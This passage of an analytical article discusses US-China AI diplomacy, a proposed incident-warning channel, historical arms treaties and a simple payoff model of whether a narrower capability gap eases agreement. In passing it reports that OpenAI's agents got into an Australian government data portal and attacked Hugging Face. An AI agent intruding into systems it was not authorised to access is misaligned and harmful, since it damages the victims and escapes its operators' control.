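At the global level, the two governments have moved apart. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain in 2023. At the third summit in that series, held in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States refused. That July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi has linked global cooperation to sharing technology, warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the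 BRICS group of emerging economies.

China's proposals would probably do more to spread AI than to control its most dangerous forms. Spreading AI is a reasonable aim for countries that can't afford American models, and China would gain customers and influence from it. The United States is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai while Trump opposes global regulation. An organisation with many members would also be a poor place to share details of an ongoing attack.

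A channel between only two countries can leave out victims elsewhere. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal, and hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The two governments could agree to pass warnings to any country whose systems are affected, without creating a new world body.

### Does a narrower gap make agreement easier?

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the American lead has helped the talks. He told AFP that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve them, though Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right, a narrower gap would make American leaders more nervous about any agreement. Bessent's remarks support this view. He defended the Shenzhen understanding by saying that it had nothing to do with competition and that the United States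 "must stay ahead".

The opposing view is that China won't accept limits that keep it in second place. Xiang Ligang, the Chinese commentator who criticised Amodei's plan, made a similar argument when he objected that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a larger American lead. Japan accepted similar limits in a 1922 treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

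A simple example shows how both views could be right. Suppose leadership in AI is worth 100 to each country, an equal agreement would give each of them half of that, and avoiding a dangerous race is worth another 15. A country should accept the agreement if

50 + 15 ≥ 100 × its chance of winning without one

In a simple example, each country values winning the AI race at 100, losing at 0, and an agreement at 65. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 80 from competing, so it refuses the agreement. If the gap narrows and it puts its chance at 60%, it accepts. But a narrow gap also makes it easier for both countries to believe they will win. If each puts its own chance at 70%, both refuse, even though they can't both be right.

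The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether the two sides agree about it. Reliable public measurements could help them agree, although in a race each side can also use them to see when the other is close. Fear of losing control of AI matters too, because it makes avoiding a race more valuable. If avoiding a race were worth 35 instead of 15, even a country with an 80% chance of winning would accept an agreement not to race.

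The record so far fits the second view slightly better. On Epoch AI's index, China's lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, the same month as the failed talks in Geneva. The governments agreed to the incident channel in 2026, when the lag was much shorter. But by then the United States had a different president, Mythos had alarmed officials, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Any of these could explain the change better than the shorter lag does.

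The gap should matter least for the incident channel, because warning a rival about an accident gives up almost none of a country's lead. It matters most for limits on training, where the two governments would have to decide whether to preserve the American lead, shrink it or let China catch up.
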